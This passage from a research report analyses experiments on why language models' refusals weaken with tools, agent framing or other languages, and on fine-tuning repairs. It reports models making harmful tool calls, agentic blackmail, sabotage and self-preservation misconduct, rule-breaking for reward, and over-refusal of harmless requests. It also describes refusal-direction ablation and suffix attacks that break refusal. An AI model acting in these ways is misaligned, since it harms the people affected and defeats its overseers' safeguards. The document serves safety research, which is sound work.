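A chat prompt becomes an agent prompt through a few additions, such as a new system prompt, a list of tools and an instruction to act. An experimenter can make these additions one at a time and measure refusal after each. This makes it easier to tell which change weakened refusal than with translation, which changes nearly every word of a request at once.

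### Fitting a dose-response curve

A dose-response experiment changes one feature by degrees and keeps everything else about the request fixed. The dose could be the number of tools in the prompt, the share of a sentence left in English, or the severity of the harm. Every request should appear at every dose, with several runs each and a harmless partner. A logistic curve usually describes the results well enough:

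R(x) = c / (1 + exp(−s(x − m))).

R(x) is the refusal rate at dose x, c is the ceiling, m is the midpoint (the dose at which refusal reaches half its ceiling), and s is the slope. The slope is positive if refusal rises with the dose, as it should when the dose is severity, and negative if refusal falls.

Suppose human raters score the severity of requests from 0 to 10. In chat, a hypothetical model's refusal curve has a ceiling of 100%, a midpoint of 3 and a slope of 2. The table shows the model's refusal rates if adding tools changes only one of these numbers.

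| | Severity 1 | Severity 5 | Severity 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 2% | 98% | 100% |
| Tools move the midpoint to 6 | 0% | 12% | 98% |
| Tools flatten the slope to 0.5 | 27% | 73% | 92% |
| Tools lower the ceiling to 60% | 1% | 59% | 60% |

An experiment that used only requests of severity 5 would find a fall in refusal in all three cases. Across the whole range, the cases point to different explanations:

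- **A moved midpoint** means the model still refuses the worst requests but needs more harm before it does so. Either version of mismatched generalisation could cause this. To separate them, the experimenter can plot refusal against the model's internal harm score instead of the human ratings. If the model registers less harm, the requests slide down the same curve. If its refusal threshold has risen, the curve itself moves.
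- **A flatter slope** means refusal depends less on severity. The harm signal may have become noisier, which fits the recognition version, or the model may be reacting to surface cues that only loosely track severity.
- **A lower ceiling** means the model answers some requests however harmful they are. Token-shallow alignment predicts this if the tool format sometimes displaces the refusal opening. A missing cue could also cause it.

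When an experiment changes the setting in steps from chat to tool use, a sudden drop in safe behavior suggests a cue or a format effect only if it occurs when a single component of the setting changes. A gradual decline as the setting gets further from the training data suggests narrow coverage, but few developers publish that data, so experimenters have to guess the distance.

### What can mislead in a curve

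An average refusal curve can be smooth even if every request has a sharp drop, because the drops may come at different doses. If repeated runs at the midpoint show that half the requests always get a refusal and the other half never do, the individual curves are steep.

Ceiling effects are harder to avoid. Suppose a step lowers the log-odds of refusal by 2. If the model starts at 99.8%, refusal falls to 98.5%, a change few experiments would detect. If it starts at 73%, refusal falls to 27%. The same step can therefore look harmless in one model and very harmful in another, so the test set should include requests that the model refuses only some of the time.

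A step may also change two things at once. Adding tools makes the prompt longer, which can itself affect a model's behavior. Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025), in *When Refusals Fail*, added up to 200,000 tokens of padding to tasks from AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful multi-step tasks with simulated tools. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to 40%, while Grok 4 Fast's fell steeply from about 80%. Both models also got much worse at harmless tasks, with Grok's score dropping to zero. The experimenter therefore has to measure ability as well as refusal at every step.

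Varying the order of the steps also helps. If refusal always drops when the tool list is added, the list is probably responsible. If refusal drops at the third addition, whatever that addition is, the additions probably weaken the signal together until it falls below the threshold.

The same method works for steering strength. Zhang and colleagues subtracted each model's own direction from its activations at two strengths and found that the larger one always reduced refusal more. Random directions of the same length changed refusal by at most two percentage points, so the size of the change to the activations doesn't explain the effect by itself. Harmless requests are an equally important control. Joad and colleagues plotted refusal of harmful and harmless prompts against steering strength and found that the gap between the curves was widest at intermediate strengths, so a test at one large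 strength would have missed most of the selectivity.

### Five versions of the same requests

The most complete stepwise study of tool use so far is by Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They gave eight open models of 8 to 70 billion parameters the same AgentHarm requests in five versions:

1. **Chat.** The system prompt describes a helpful assistant, there are no tools, and the user asks for an answer in prose.
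2. **Agentic framing.** The system prompt describes an autonomous assistant and urges it to call tools, but the prompt doesn't list any.
3. **Tools visible.** The prompt lists seven general tools and the ones needed for the harmful task. The user still asks for prose, and the system prompt doesn't urge tool calls.
4. **Tools visible, calls urged.** The system prompt from the second version returns.
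5. **Told to act.** The user asks the model to carry out the task with the tools.

The researchers used three wordings of the final instruction and sampled eight answers for each. These are the refusal rates for harmful requests:

| Model | Chat | Agentic framing | Tools visible | Tools visible, calls urged | Told to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1% | 96.3% | 55.1% | 39.5% | 9.6% |
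| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2% | 97.4% | 71.5% | 64.2% | 60.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1% | 99.0% | 78.7% | 74.4% | 53.7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8% | 96.9% | 81.1% | 73.0% | 29.5% |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5% | 80.6% | 64.2% | 53.5% | 45.4% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5% | 94.0% | 87.1% | 85.0% | 78.0% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5% | 92.1% | 85.7% | 79.1% | 67.3% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 99.8% | 98.1% | 88.9% | 82.6% | 79.4% |

The five versions are categories without a natural spacing, so fitting a logistic curve to them would mean little, but the differences between them are still informative. Between agentic framing and the fourth version, the only change to the prompt is the tool list, and refusal falls by 9 to 57 points. The instruction to act then lowers refusal by another 3 to 44 points. In Qwen3 32B, this instruction lowers refusal more than the tool list does, so no single component is the main cause in every model.

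Earlier work had mostly compared the two ends of this sequence. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu (2026) found that two models committed no violations in text-only runs but had violation rates of up to 85% with tools, under the same prompts and policies. Rodríguez and colleagues point out that this comparison can't separate the effect of seeing the tools from the effect of having permission to use them. Their experiments with intermediate versions separate the two, and show that much of the decline in safety happens while the user is still asking for prose.

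Agentic framing alone seems to change refusal rates little, but this may partly be a ceiling effect. Refusal rose by about eight points in Llama 3.1 70B and Ministral, which had the lowest refusal rates in chat and so the most room to rise. Llama's rise probably doesn't reflect extra caution, because its refusals of harmless requests also jumped, from about 43% to 80%, under a prompt that referred to tools it didn't have.

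A bigger problem with the chat baseline is that AgentHarm requests ask for actions, and a chat model without tools may refuse because it can't act. The eight models refused between 30% and 82% of harmless requests in chat. In Qwen3 8B, gpt-oss and both Gemma models, over 90% of the answers to harmful requests cited the harm, so their baselines are fairly reliable. Llama 3.1 8B cited the harm in only 29% of its answers to harmful requests and refused without a reason in 65%. It also refused 21% of harmless requests without a reason, so part of its large drop in refusals may come from gaining tools.

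The scoring also changes when tools are added. A language model judged the chat answers, while a program checked the tool versions for calls to the functions that the harmful task needs. The program can't detect harmful content written in prose, and it can miss attempts that fail because the model is bad at calling tools. Both errors would make the fall look too small.

Finally, the main results cover only the model's first turn. In a test where models worked through whole tasks, the refusal rates of seven models changed by at most about seven points. Llama 3.1 8B was again the exception, refusing 7.5% of the time in a single turn and 31.6% over several turns. Its 9.6% therefore doesn't reliably predict what it would do in a long task.

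A smaller replication makes it less likely that the whole effect is specific to AgentHarm. It used 250 scenarios in which the system prompt forbade sharing other people's private information. The refusal rate fell from 99.6% to 0.4% in Llama 3.1 8B and from 81.6% to 70.8% in Gemma 4 31B. In gpt-oss it fell by only 4.4 percentage points, which could be chance.

### The refusal threshold with tools

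Rodríguez and colleagues computed a harmfulness direction in each setting to find out whether tools make harm harder for the model to detect or weaken its response to harm. The direction from chat separated harmful and harmless tool prompts with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.91, so at least some information about harm carries over from chat to tool use.

They then plotted the refusal rate against the harm score. With tools, refusal rose almost like a step, and all eight models had a refusal threshold within the range of harmful requests' scores. In chat, the curve was much flatter, and five models had a threshold below the score of every harmful request. Among the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, refusal was 43 to 98 points higher in chat than with tools at matched scores. The difference was smaller among the most harmful third.

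This is the moved midpoint from the earlier table, measured on the model's internal scale, and it supports the action version. The direction of the move is well supported, but its size is uncertain. If a model refuses every harmful request in chat, we know only that its threshold is somewhere below them. The many refusals of harmless requests also matter, because a model that refuses for lack of tools will have a flat curve in chat however it responds to harm.

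The researchers took the scores just before the first token of the answer, where Zhao and colleagues found that activations mainly represent refusal. They chose the harmfulness direction partly because chat had too few answered harmful requests for them to estimate a refusal direction. Where they could estimate both directions, the two were closely aligned. The scores may therefore reflect a decision to refuse, which would partly explain the near-step with tools.

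Tool prompts also scored lower on harm than their chat versions, by 0.70 to 1.36 standard deviations. Rodríguez and colleagues found shifts of similar size along random directions and correctly concluded that the change isn't specific to harm. But a mechanism that uses this direction to detect harm would still receive a lower score, so the fall in refusal may come from both a lower score and a higher threshold. If the shift is instead a meaningless offset, correcting for it would put the tool threshold even higher.

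Another experiment tested whether the model represents harm with the same neurons in chat and in tool use. The researchers looked in four late layers for neurons that contributed more to the harm score with tools than in chat, and for neurons with the opposite pattern. They replaced each selected neuron's activation with its average on harmless requests. As controls, they did the same to the neurons selected for the other setting and to a random set matched for layer and size of contribution.

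In all seven models other than gpt-oss, removing at least 800 of the neurons selected for one setting lowered that setting's harm score more than removing the neurons selected for the other setting did. In both settings, it also lowered the score more than removing a random set did. So the harm signal seems to come from partly different neurons in the two settings. The result didn't hold reliably for attention heads or in gpt-oss, which routes each token through only some of its components. More importantly, the experiment measured the harm score, not refusals, so it doesn't show that these neurons cause the loss of refusals.

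The researchers also gradually weakened refusal, using only requests that a model refused in both settings. When they removed increasing amounts of a refusal direction, models usually stopped refusing with tools before they stopped refusing in chat. An automated attack that improves a meaningless suffix one token at a time had a similar effect. In Llama 3.1 70B, 40 steps broke refusal for all the tool prompts they tried and none of the chat prompts. These tests used only 8 to 12 requests per model, and the attack aimed for a tool call in the tool setting but an agreeable opening in chat. A higher threshold for refusing with tools would produce the same fragility, because a request just above the threshold needs only a small change to fall below it.

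### Which part of the tool context does the damage

The tool list used by Rodríguez and colleagues shows the model that the harmful action is possible, lengthens the prompt, and introduces the structured format in which developers describe tools. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these three effects.

They started from 400 harmful requests for tool use and changed each one just enough to make a harmless version. In Llama 3.1 8B, the full agent prompt cut the refusal rate on harmful requests from 58% to 3%. They then added the components one at a time in three models and measured how well a direction taken from chat still separated harmful from harmless requests. The values below are AUCs.

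| Prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.927 | 0.901 | 0.921 |
| Role description added | 0.933 | 0.894 | 0.916 |
| Tool-use instructions added | 0.891 | 0.863 | 0.885 |
| Tool specifications added | 0.740 | 0.786 | 0.815 |
| Chat, padded to the same length | 0.916 | 0.867 | 0.904 |
| Full prompt, tools described in plain text | 0.885 | 0.845 | 0.898 |
| Full prompt, tool descriptions made meaningless | 0.776 | 0.770 | 0.827 |

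The largest drop in separation comes with the tool specifications, which give each tool's name, purpose and arguments in JSON. The added length explains little of this drop, except perhaps in Qwen, where padding alone accounts for about 30% of the total drop. Describing the same tools in plain text restores most of the separation in Llama and Mistral and about half in Qwen. Replacing the words in the JSON with invented ones restores little. The format therefore seems to matter more than what the tools do.

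The table measures a signal rather than refusal itself, and the chat direction may fit agent prompts less well. When Pan and colleagues computed a new direction from Llama's agent prompts, the AUC was 0.834, so about half the apparent loss came from a change in the signal's form. Switching to plain text also removes the JSON formatting and a strong hint that the answer should be a tool call at the same time.

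Two further tests link the format to behaviour. The researchers computed the average change in Llama's activations when tool descriptions switch from plain text to JSON, then subtracted it in increasing amounts while the model answered harmful agent prompts.

| Dose | Made the harmful call | Refused | Unusable output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 5% | 0% |
| 4 | 45% | 47.5% | 7.5% |
| 8 | 2.5% | 20% | 77.5% |
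| 12 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

At a dose of 4, nearly all of the reduction in harmful calls comes from real refusals. At 8, harmful calls almost disappear, but mostly because the model no longer produces anything usable. Measuring only harmful calls would therefore make a dose of 8 look like a near-perfect remedy.

In the other test, each model judged whether a request was safe before acting on it. Describing the tools in plain text instead of JSON during this judging step raised refusal rates on AgentHarm from 6.2% to 72.2% in Llama and from 36.9% to 73.3% in Qwen. The rate rose less in Gemini 3.1 Flash (70.5% to 79.5%) and fell in GPT-5.4 mini (66.4% to 57.4%).

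Pan and colleagues suggest that training on tool use teaches models to treat JSON specifications as a signal to act. The specifications would then be a surface cue that promotes compliance, whereas in surface-cue triggering, models stop refusing because a cue is lost. Narrow coverage predicts the same result if safety training contained few prompts in this format. Epifantsev and colleagues found that a required answer format can suppress refusal without tools in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, so the effect may come from structured answers more generally. Testing JSON specifications in a prompt that allows only a written reply would help separate the effect of the input format from that of the answer format.

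### Why the refusal signal is only a partial cause

Gupta and colleagues' *Behavior Beyond Text*, the source of this report's opening example, also measured what happens inside the model. Its 2,304 prompts cover finance, healthcare, education and law. Each request appears in chat, with tools, and with tools plus pressure, such as a claim to have override access. Pressure raised the conditioned divergence from 52% to 66% in Qwen3 14B and from 29% to 35% in Mistral 7B. In the other three models, the tool setting alone produced a conditioned divergence of 10% to 23%, and pressure did not increase it.

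If an internal signal explains the gap between chat and tool use, it should fall when researchers add tools and be lower on requests where the model fails, and restoring it should bring back safe behaviour. Gupta and colleagues tested all three predictions with what they call a refusal direction, although the way they constructed it makes it a harmfulness direction.

The signal fell significantly in four of the five models, and a lower value predicted unsafe calls in all five, with an AUC of 0.76 to 0.86. Llama 3.1 70B had the highest AUC, but its average signal barely changed when tools appeared. The signal therefore helps predict which tool requests Llama is likely to mishandle, but it doesn't explain why Llama mishandles more requests with tools than in chat.

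For the third test, the researchers patched the signal in each tool run back to its value in the matching chat run.

| Model | Unsafe calls that reverted | By making a safe call | By making no call | Remaining calls that were unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 24% | 9% | 15% | 89% |
| Mistral 7B | 20% | 6% | 13% | 93% |
| Command R 7B | 34% | 6% | 29% | 92% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 90% | 3% | 87% | 80% |
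| Llama 3.1 70B | 13% | 3% | 9% | 96% |

In four models, restoring the signal prevented between 13% and 34% of the unsafe calls that tools had added, so the signal looks like a partial cause. Restoring it should have prevented all of them if it were the whole cause, and no more than chance or a random disturbance would if it played no part. Most of the prevented calls disappeared instead of becoming safe ones, so the signal seems to control whether the model makes a call more than which call it makes.

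Gemma's 90% may not be a real exception, because only 13% of its test prompts led to unsafe calls in the first place, and nearly all of the reversions consisted of missing calls. It is also somewhat unclear what the signal represents, since removing it made Qwen and Gemma refuse more harmful chat requests rather than fewer. However, the patch changed only one number in one layer, so the refusal mechanism as a whole could explain more of the failures than these figures suggest.

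The steering results show the same trade-off at different doses. In Mistral, a small dose made the model more selective, cutting unsafe calls from 27% to 17% of harmful prompts while leaving harmless tool use at about half. Roughly doubling the dose cut unsafe calls to 1%, but it did not make the model more selective because harmless tool use also fell, to 5%.

### Closed models and models that reason

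Rodríguez and colleagues tested eight models and Gupta and colleagues tested five, all of them open. *Tool Specifications Matter* includes two commercial models, but only in its tests of behaviour. Closed models may behave differently, and the evidence on them suggests a smaller loss, though the tasks also differ.

In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models harmful questions about images, with and without tools for zooming, reading text, tagging and running code. With tools, the rate of failure to refuse rose in every model, by 2.3 points in GPT-5.4, 4.7 in Claude Opus 4.7 and 12.6 in GLM-5V-Turbo. These tools only help a model inspect an image, whereas the AgentHarm tools can carry out the harmful act, so the effect may be smaller than in AgentHarm because of the tools and not the models.

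Their controls suggest that the content of the tool output wasn't the main cause of the failures. A fake zoom tool that returned the original image gave almost the same failure rate as a real one (34.2% and 34.0%). In the five closed models, tools raised the failure rate by about four points whether the prompt was short or elaborate, while the prompt's structure alone changed it by at most half a point.

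Takehi and colleagues also found that failures became more common as a model made more tool calls, and suggest that the growing context buries the harmful request. However, the model chose how many calls to make, and a model that has decided to refuse has little reason to keep calling tools, so refusing may lead to fewer calls. Repeating the original request just before the answer did reduce failures, which is better evidence for their explanation. An experimenter could determine whether more calls cause more failures by randomly assigning each request a fixed number of earlier tool calls.

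The other gap is the effect of reasoning. Rodríguez and colleagues switched reasoning off where the model allowed it, and Gupta and colleagues also ran their models without it. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that the chain of thought itself influences whether a model refuses. A model that reasons might notice the harm after reading the tool list and refuse after all, or it might find a justification for acting, so the thresholds measured without reasoning may not apply to it.

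## Fine-tuning experiments that change one thing at a time

All three explanations are claims about what safety training did, but the tests so far examine models that developers had already trained. Two such models usually differ in data, size and training method at once. An experimenter who trains the models can change one thing and keep the rest fixed. If refusal then differs by more than it does between repeated runs of the same training setup, the change caused the difference.

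### Three repairs from one starting model

The experiment starts with a model that refuses well in English chat and badly in several target settings. The experimenter copies it and gives each copy a different kind of extra training:

- The range arm gets harmful and harmless requests in new languages or formats, with ordinary refusals and ordinary answers.
- The recovery arm stays in English chat. Its answers to harmful requests begin harmfully and then turn into refusals, the remedy that Qi and colleagues proposed for shallow alignment. The training loss should cover only the refusal part, so that the model doesn't practise writing the harmful opening.
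- The cue arm also stays in English chat. Its requests come equally from the four groups of the two-by-two test, so alarming words no longer predict harm.
- A control arm gets more of what the model has already seen, which is English refusals with ordinary wording and harmless answers.

Every arm needs the same number of examples, the same share of harmful ones and the same amount of computation. These requirements can conflict, because a refusal in Khmer takes more tokens than the same refusal in English. The experimenter then has to match the arms on either examples or tokens, and should check that the result doesn't depend on that choice.

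At least one target setting must stay out of all the training data. Suppose the range arm includes Swahili but not Yoruba, and the copies refuse harmful requests at these invented rates:

| Arm | English | Swahili | Yoruba |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 95% | 50% | 40% |
| Range | 95% | 90% | 70% |
| Recovery | 95% | 53% | 44% |
| Cue | 95% | 58% | 49% |

The 90% in Swahili is weak evidence, because the range arm trained on Swahili refusals. Yoruba is more informative. The control arm has a 55-point gap between English and Yoruba. The range arm closes 30 points of that gap (55%), the cue arm 9 (16%) and the recovery arm 4 (7%). This pattern would favour narrow coverage, with a possible small contribution from surface cues. The shares don't have to add up to 100%, since two repairs can fix the same failures.

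Researchers have tried all three repairs separately. Qi and colleagues trained models to recover and tested them against attacks. Liu and colleagues trained against word and template cues, then tested for false refusals and on prompts without the template. The closest study to the range arm, described below, varied the languages in the training data. None of these groups ran all three arms from one starting model, and their results aren't comparable because the models and tests differ.

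### Matching the copies before comparing them

A model that has lost ability can look safe in training experiments too, so the copies need to score similarly on harmless tasks in the target setting and refuse harmless requests there at similar rates.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, gives an example of matched ability. Shen used reinforcement learning to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on simulated work tasks where breaking a stated rule, such as a limit on paid requests, earned a higher score. One version received only the task score, and another also lost a point if it broke a rule. Shen then tested both on 32 unseen tasks of a different kind, in which the rules about evidence changed during the work. Both versions completed all of the real work, but the share of tasks completed without a violation was 53.1% for one and 89.1% for the version with the penalty. Lost ability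 can't explain that difference. (The tasks measured rule-following and not refusal, and the instructions stated the rules.)

The copies should also be equally safe in the source setting. Suppose the control arm refuses 95% of harmful requests in English and 50% in Swahili, and a repaired copy refuses 99% and 62%. The gap has shrunk from 45 points to 37. But the log-odds of refusal rose by 1.65 in English and only 0.49 in Swahili, so the repair may have strengthened refusal in both languages, with a smaller effect in Swahili. If the experimenter saves each copy at many points during training, they can compare versions with the same refusal rate in English. They should choose these versions without looking at how the copies respond to harmful requests in the target setting. Reporting the comparison at equal computation is also useful, because matching on something that the training changed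 can hide part of the training's effect.

Finally, each arm needs several training runs with different random seeds, which change, for example, the order of the training examples. More test prompts can't replace more runs. If the scores from five runs of each arm have a standard deviation of 4 points, the 95% margin of error on the difference between two arms is about 6 points, even with a million prompts. The recovery arm's 4-point gain in Yoruba in the invented table could then be due to chance.

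### Removing refusal and retraining it in different languages

Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, ran the experiment closest to the range arm. They built RefusEU, a dataset in 12 European languages that pairs each harmful question with a refusal and a harmful answer. They started from 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3.1 in which other developers had ablated the refusal direction, and retrained refusal using DPO with different mixes of languages.

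The table shows the share of harmful test questions that led to harmful answers. The larger languages are English, German, Italian, French, Spanish and Portuguese. The smaller ones are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

| Training | Examples | 8B, larger languages | 8B, smaller languages | 70B, larger languages | 70B, smaller languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | – | 2.0% | 18.5% | 1.6% | 4.4% |
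| Refusal removed | – | 59.8% | 59.0% | 67.2% | 68.7% |
| English only | 2,889 | 1.8% | 3.3% | 1.2% | 9.1% |
| Six larger languages | 17,334 | 2.6% | 3.9% | 0.6% | 5.2% |
| All except English | 31,779 | 1.4% | 2.9% | 1.2% | 2.9% |
| All 12 languages | 34,668 | 1.1% | 6.0% | 0.2% | 0.8% |

Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone isn't enough. The larger model's results support this: after English-only training, it still gave harmful answers to 19.8% of questions in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak, compared with 1.5% and 0.7% after training on a balanced mix of all 12 languages. The paper describes the balanced mix as the best for both models, but the smaller model gave fewer harmful answers after English-only training (2.5% averaged over all languages) than after the balanced mix (3.5%), even though the balanced mix had 12 times as much data.

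That difference in data also weakens the result for the larger model, because more examples in any language might have helped. An equal comparison would spread 2,889 examples over the 12 languages, or about 240 each.

Another set of runs with the smaller model comes closer to changing one thing at a time, because each run used only one language's share of the data. If coverage of the test language mattered most, training in that language should have worked best. But in 7 of the 11 languages other than English, training in English left fewer harmful answers than training in the language itself. The model trained in English gave harmful answers to 6.2% of Latvian questions, compared with 8.1% for the model trained in Latvian. The Latvian-trained model also gave harmful answers to 35% of English questions.

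This doesn't prove that English refusals transfer well, for at least three reasons. First, after English-only training, the smaller model often stopped answering in the language of the question, with drops of nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. If it replied in English, it may have been refusing by switching back to the training language. Second, the training questions were all harmful and the preferred answer was always a refusal, so a model could have learned to refuse nearly anything. Krasnodębska and colleagues scored answers to harmless prompts for fluency and correctness, which would catch some of this, but they didn't count how often the models refused those prompts. Third, the test questions came from the same generator as the training questions and covered the same kinds of harm.

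The study also started from a safety-trained model whose refusal direction had been ablated. Ablation doesn't erase what a model knows about harm, and the original safety training may have left other traces. Training on English examples could therefore have reconnected a mechanism that already worked in several languages. The study shows how refusal comes back after ablation, which may differ from how a model first learns it.

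### The claim that safe behaviour is harder to generalise

All three repairs are based on the assumption that better training would make safety transfer about as well as ability does. Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) doubt this and offer a rival to all three explanations in *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* They argue that safe behaviour depends on the task in a more complicated way than completing the task does, so it is harder to learn from examples even if nothing is wrong with the training.

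For example, if a drone's target moves a metre, the direct route barely changes, but the safe route around an obstacle might switch from the left side to the right. A learner trained on only a few targets can interpolate the direct route to a new one, but it may choose the wrong side of the obstacle.

Slutzky and colleagues measure this sensitivity with the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest amount by which the right behaviour changes for a given change in the task:

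Lip(f) = the largest value of ‖f(task 1) − f(task 2)‖ / ‖task 1 − task 2‖.

They prove a result for a simple control problem, in which a controller keeps a system close to a desired state and a safe controller must also withstand the worst possible disturbance. Under some technical conditions,

Lip(safe) ≥ α³ / (a(2 + 4b²r)) × Lip(unsafe).

Here a measures how much of the system's state carries over to the next step, b how strongly actions affect it, and r how lightly actions are penalized. α is at most 1 and depends on how these properties align in the system. When α, b and r all equal 1, the multiplier is 1/(6a). If a is 0.1, the multiplier is 1.7, so the safe controller must be more sensitive to the task. If a is 0.25, the multiplier is only 0.7, and the theorem doesn't guarantee this. In simulations, the safe controller was consistently more sensitive, including in cases that the theorem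 doesn't cover.

The researchers trained one copy of a model to imitate a safe teacher and another to imitate a teacher that ignored safety, then compared how far each copy deviated from its own teacher. In the language-model version, GPT-5.2 was the teacher, with or without safety rules in its prompt, and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model learned customer-management tasks in a simulated browser.

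| Setting | Teacher | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone navigation | Safe, avoids marked regions | 0.61 | 144.69 |
| | Safe, withstands disturbances | 0.71 | 194.16 |
| | Ignores safety | 0.33 | 24.81 |
| Customer management | Safe | 16.48 | 25.94 |
| | Ignores safety | 15.77 | 16.93 |

In customer management, the copies imitated their teachers about equally well on training tasks, but only the one with the safe teacher did much worse on new tasks. Poor learning of the training examples therefore can't explain the difference.

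It is less clear how widely this applies. The error includes any mismatch with the teacher, dangerous or not. The safety rules covered matters like warning a user about an invalid email address, rather than refusing harmful requests. The new tasks were different jobs in the same language and format. A harmful request translated into Swahili calls for the same decision as the English original, so an argument about new tasks explains little of the language gap. The argument seems more relevant to tool use, where the safe action can depend on details of the job.

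A fourth arm could be added to the three-arm design to test the rival explanation that complicated rules transfer poorly in general. The experimenter would teach a copy of the model a rule unrelated to harm but about as complicated as the safety rule, such as declining requests about a list of arbitrary topics. If this rule transfers to Swahili or tool use as badly as refusal does, the rival explanation is right. If it transfers well, the problem is specific to how the model learned safety.

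### Why chat training left misconduct in agents

The training studies from Anthropic and OpenAI mostly measure misconduct or broad alignment instead of refusal. In a typical test, the model works as an agent, discovers that it will be replaced, and has an opportunity to blackmail someone. Nobody makes a harmful request, so there is no refusal in chat to compare with, and the conditioned divergence can't be calculated. A method that prevents blackmail might not make the model refuse a Swahili request for a weapon. The studies are still useful because they change one part of training and measure behaviour far from the training data.

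In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) describe how Anthropic investigated such misconduct in its Claude 4 models. They considered three possible causes: safety training had accidentally rewarded the behaviour, training for other abilities had generalised badly, or safety training had left a gap in which the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it about AI characters. They now think the gap was largely responsible. The vast majority of the safety data at the time was ordinary chat without tools, so this explanation is essentially mismatched generalisation.

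Part of their argument is that misconduct fell during further reinforcement learning, even in a model without special preparation, which suggests that this training wasn't rewarding the misconduct. But that experiment used a smaller model and only environments aimed at harmlessness, so it is weak evidence about training for other abilities.

They also tried to repair Claude Sonnet 4 with different datasets. The figures are averages over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime.

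| Added training | Misconduct |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with safe actions | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, with safe actions and ethical reasons | about 3% |
| The same with reasons, almost three times as much data | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas, after careful rewriting | about 1% |
| Advice to users, without the final rewriting | 19% |

The comparison between 15% and 3% is the most informative. Both datasets covered situations very close to the tests and showed the model acting safely, but the better answers also explained why. Covering the right situations was not enough by itself. The reasons appeared in the visible answer, since the models didn't use a separate chain of thought. Kutasov and colleagues found similar results for some of the datasets after cutting each to 8,000 transcripts, so the number of examples doesn't explain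 the difference.

Each of the explanations can account for this result. Answers with reasons may carry safety training further into the answer, as the recovery arm does. They may also make the model less dependent on surface features, as *Refuse without Refusal* found for false refusals. If the problem is narrow coverage, reasons may help because they apply to more situations than actions do. A control with answers of the same length but irrelevant explanations would at least separate the effect of the reasons' content from the effect of the extra text.

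Held-out settings matter because a model can do well on tests that resemble its training data and still misbehave elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on test-like scenarios, had a blackmail rate near zero but misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from those scenarios. The advice dataset contained only chats in which a user faced a dilemma, yet it worked as well as a dataset 28 times its size that resembled the tests, and the model trained on it did better on a wider audit.

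In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues added descriptions of tools to harmful chat requests used in reinforcement learning. The tools were never useful for the request, but mixing in these versions made misconduct fall faster during training. They call the effect substantial in their introduction and small but significant in their results. This fits the idea that safety training should cover the format of tool use, even without any real agent tasks.

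It also fits the suggestion by Pan and colleagues that tool specifications act as a cue to comply, because training on these chats would weaken that association. But the researchers changed the system prompts at the same time. Some of the new prompts described situations that supposedly made the harmful request acceptable, so the model may have learned to resist pressure from the prompt. Four arms would separate these effects: unused tools alone, new system prompts alone, both, and neither.

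One small test points towards surface cues. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, though it still misbehaved quite often under its own name. The researchers interpret this as the model detaching from the character that safety training had shaped, but a name that accompanied safe behaviour in training is also, by definition, a surface cue.

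### What a model learns before fine-tuning

Fine-tuning on the same data can transfer differently depending on how the model was trained beforehand. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) tested this by adding a stage called midtraining between pretraining and fine-tuning. In this stage, the model trains on synthetic documents that discuss a Model Spec, which describes how a developer wants the model to behave.

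In their toy example, two copies of Llama 3.1 8B were given documents that explained the same cheese preferences differently. One set attributed the preferences to the cheeses being affordable, and the other to their being American. Both copies then received identical fine-tuning on cheese preferences. Afterwards, the first copy favoured affordable items in areas like art and transport, while the second favoured American positions on politics. The fine-tuning data fitted both values equally well, and the earlier documents determined which one the model learned.

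For a more realistic test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation and fine-tuned two 32-billion-parameter Qwen models on short chats. They then measured misconduct in long tasks with tools, averaging over four seeds. Combining the documents with fine-tuning cut misconduct from 68% to 5% in Qwen2.5 and from 54% to 7% in Qwen3. Without the documents, fine-tuning that included written reasoning cut it to only 48% in Qwen2.5 and 14% in Qwen3. With much more data, this fine-tuning caught up with the combined method in Qwen3.

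The researchers also compared two longer versions of a spec with five rules. One explained the values behind each rule and the other added more detailed rules, with the same amount of training data for both. Both versions reduced misconduct, but explanations did better at stopping the model from distorting its own rules to justify harm. In Qwen2.5, the rate of this failure fell from 20% to 2% with explanations and to 12% with extra rules.

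Measuring coverage by counting the languages and formats in the fine-tuning data can't fully predict transfer, because these results show that models with identical fine-tuning can generalise differently. All three arms therefore have to start from the same model. However, the spec's subject was close to what the tests measured, so the documents themselves may have widened coverage, even though they weren't demonstrations.

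OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) found a much smaller effect. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 230,000 documents about AIs that choose well, and another on the same number about AIs that choose badly. A third copy skipped this stage. All three then went through the same reasoning training, and their general ability was similar.

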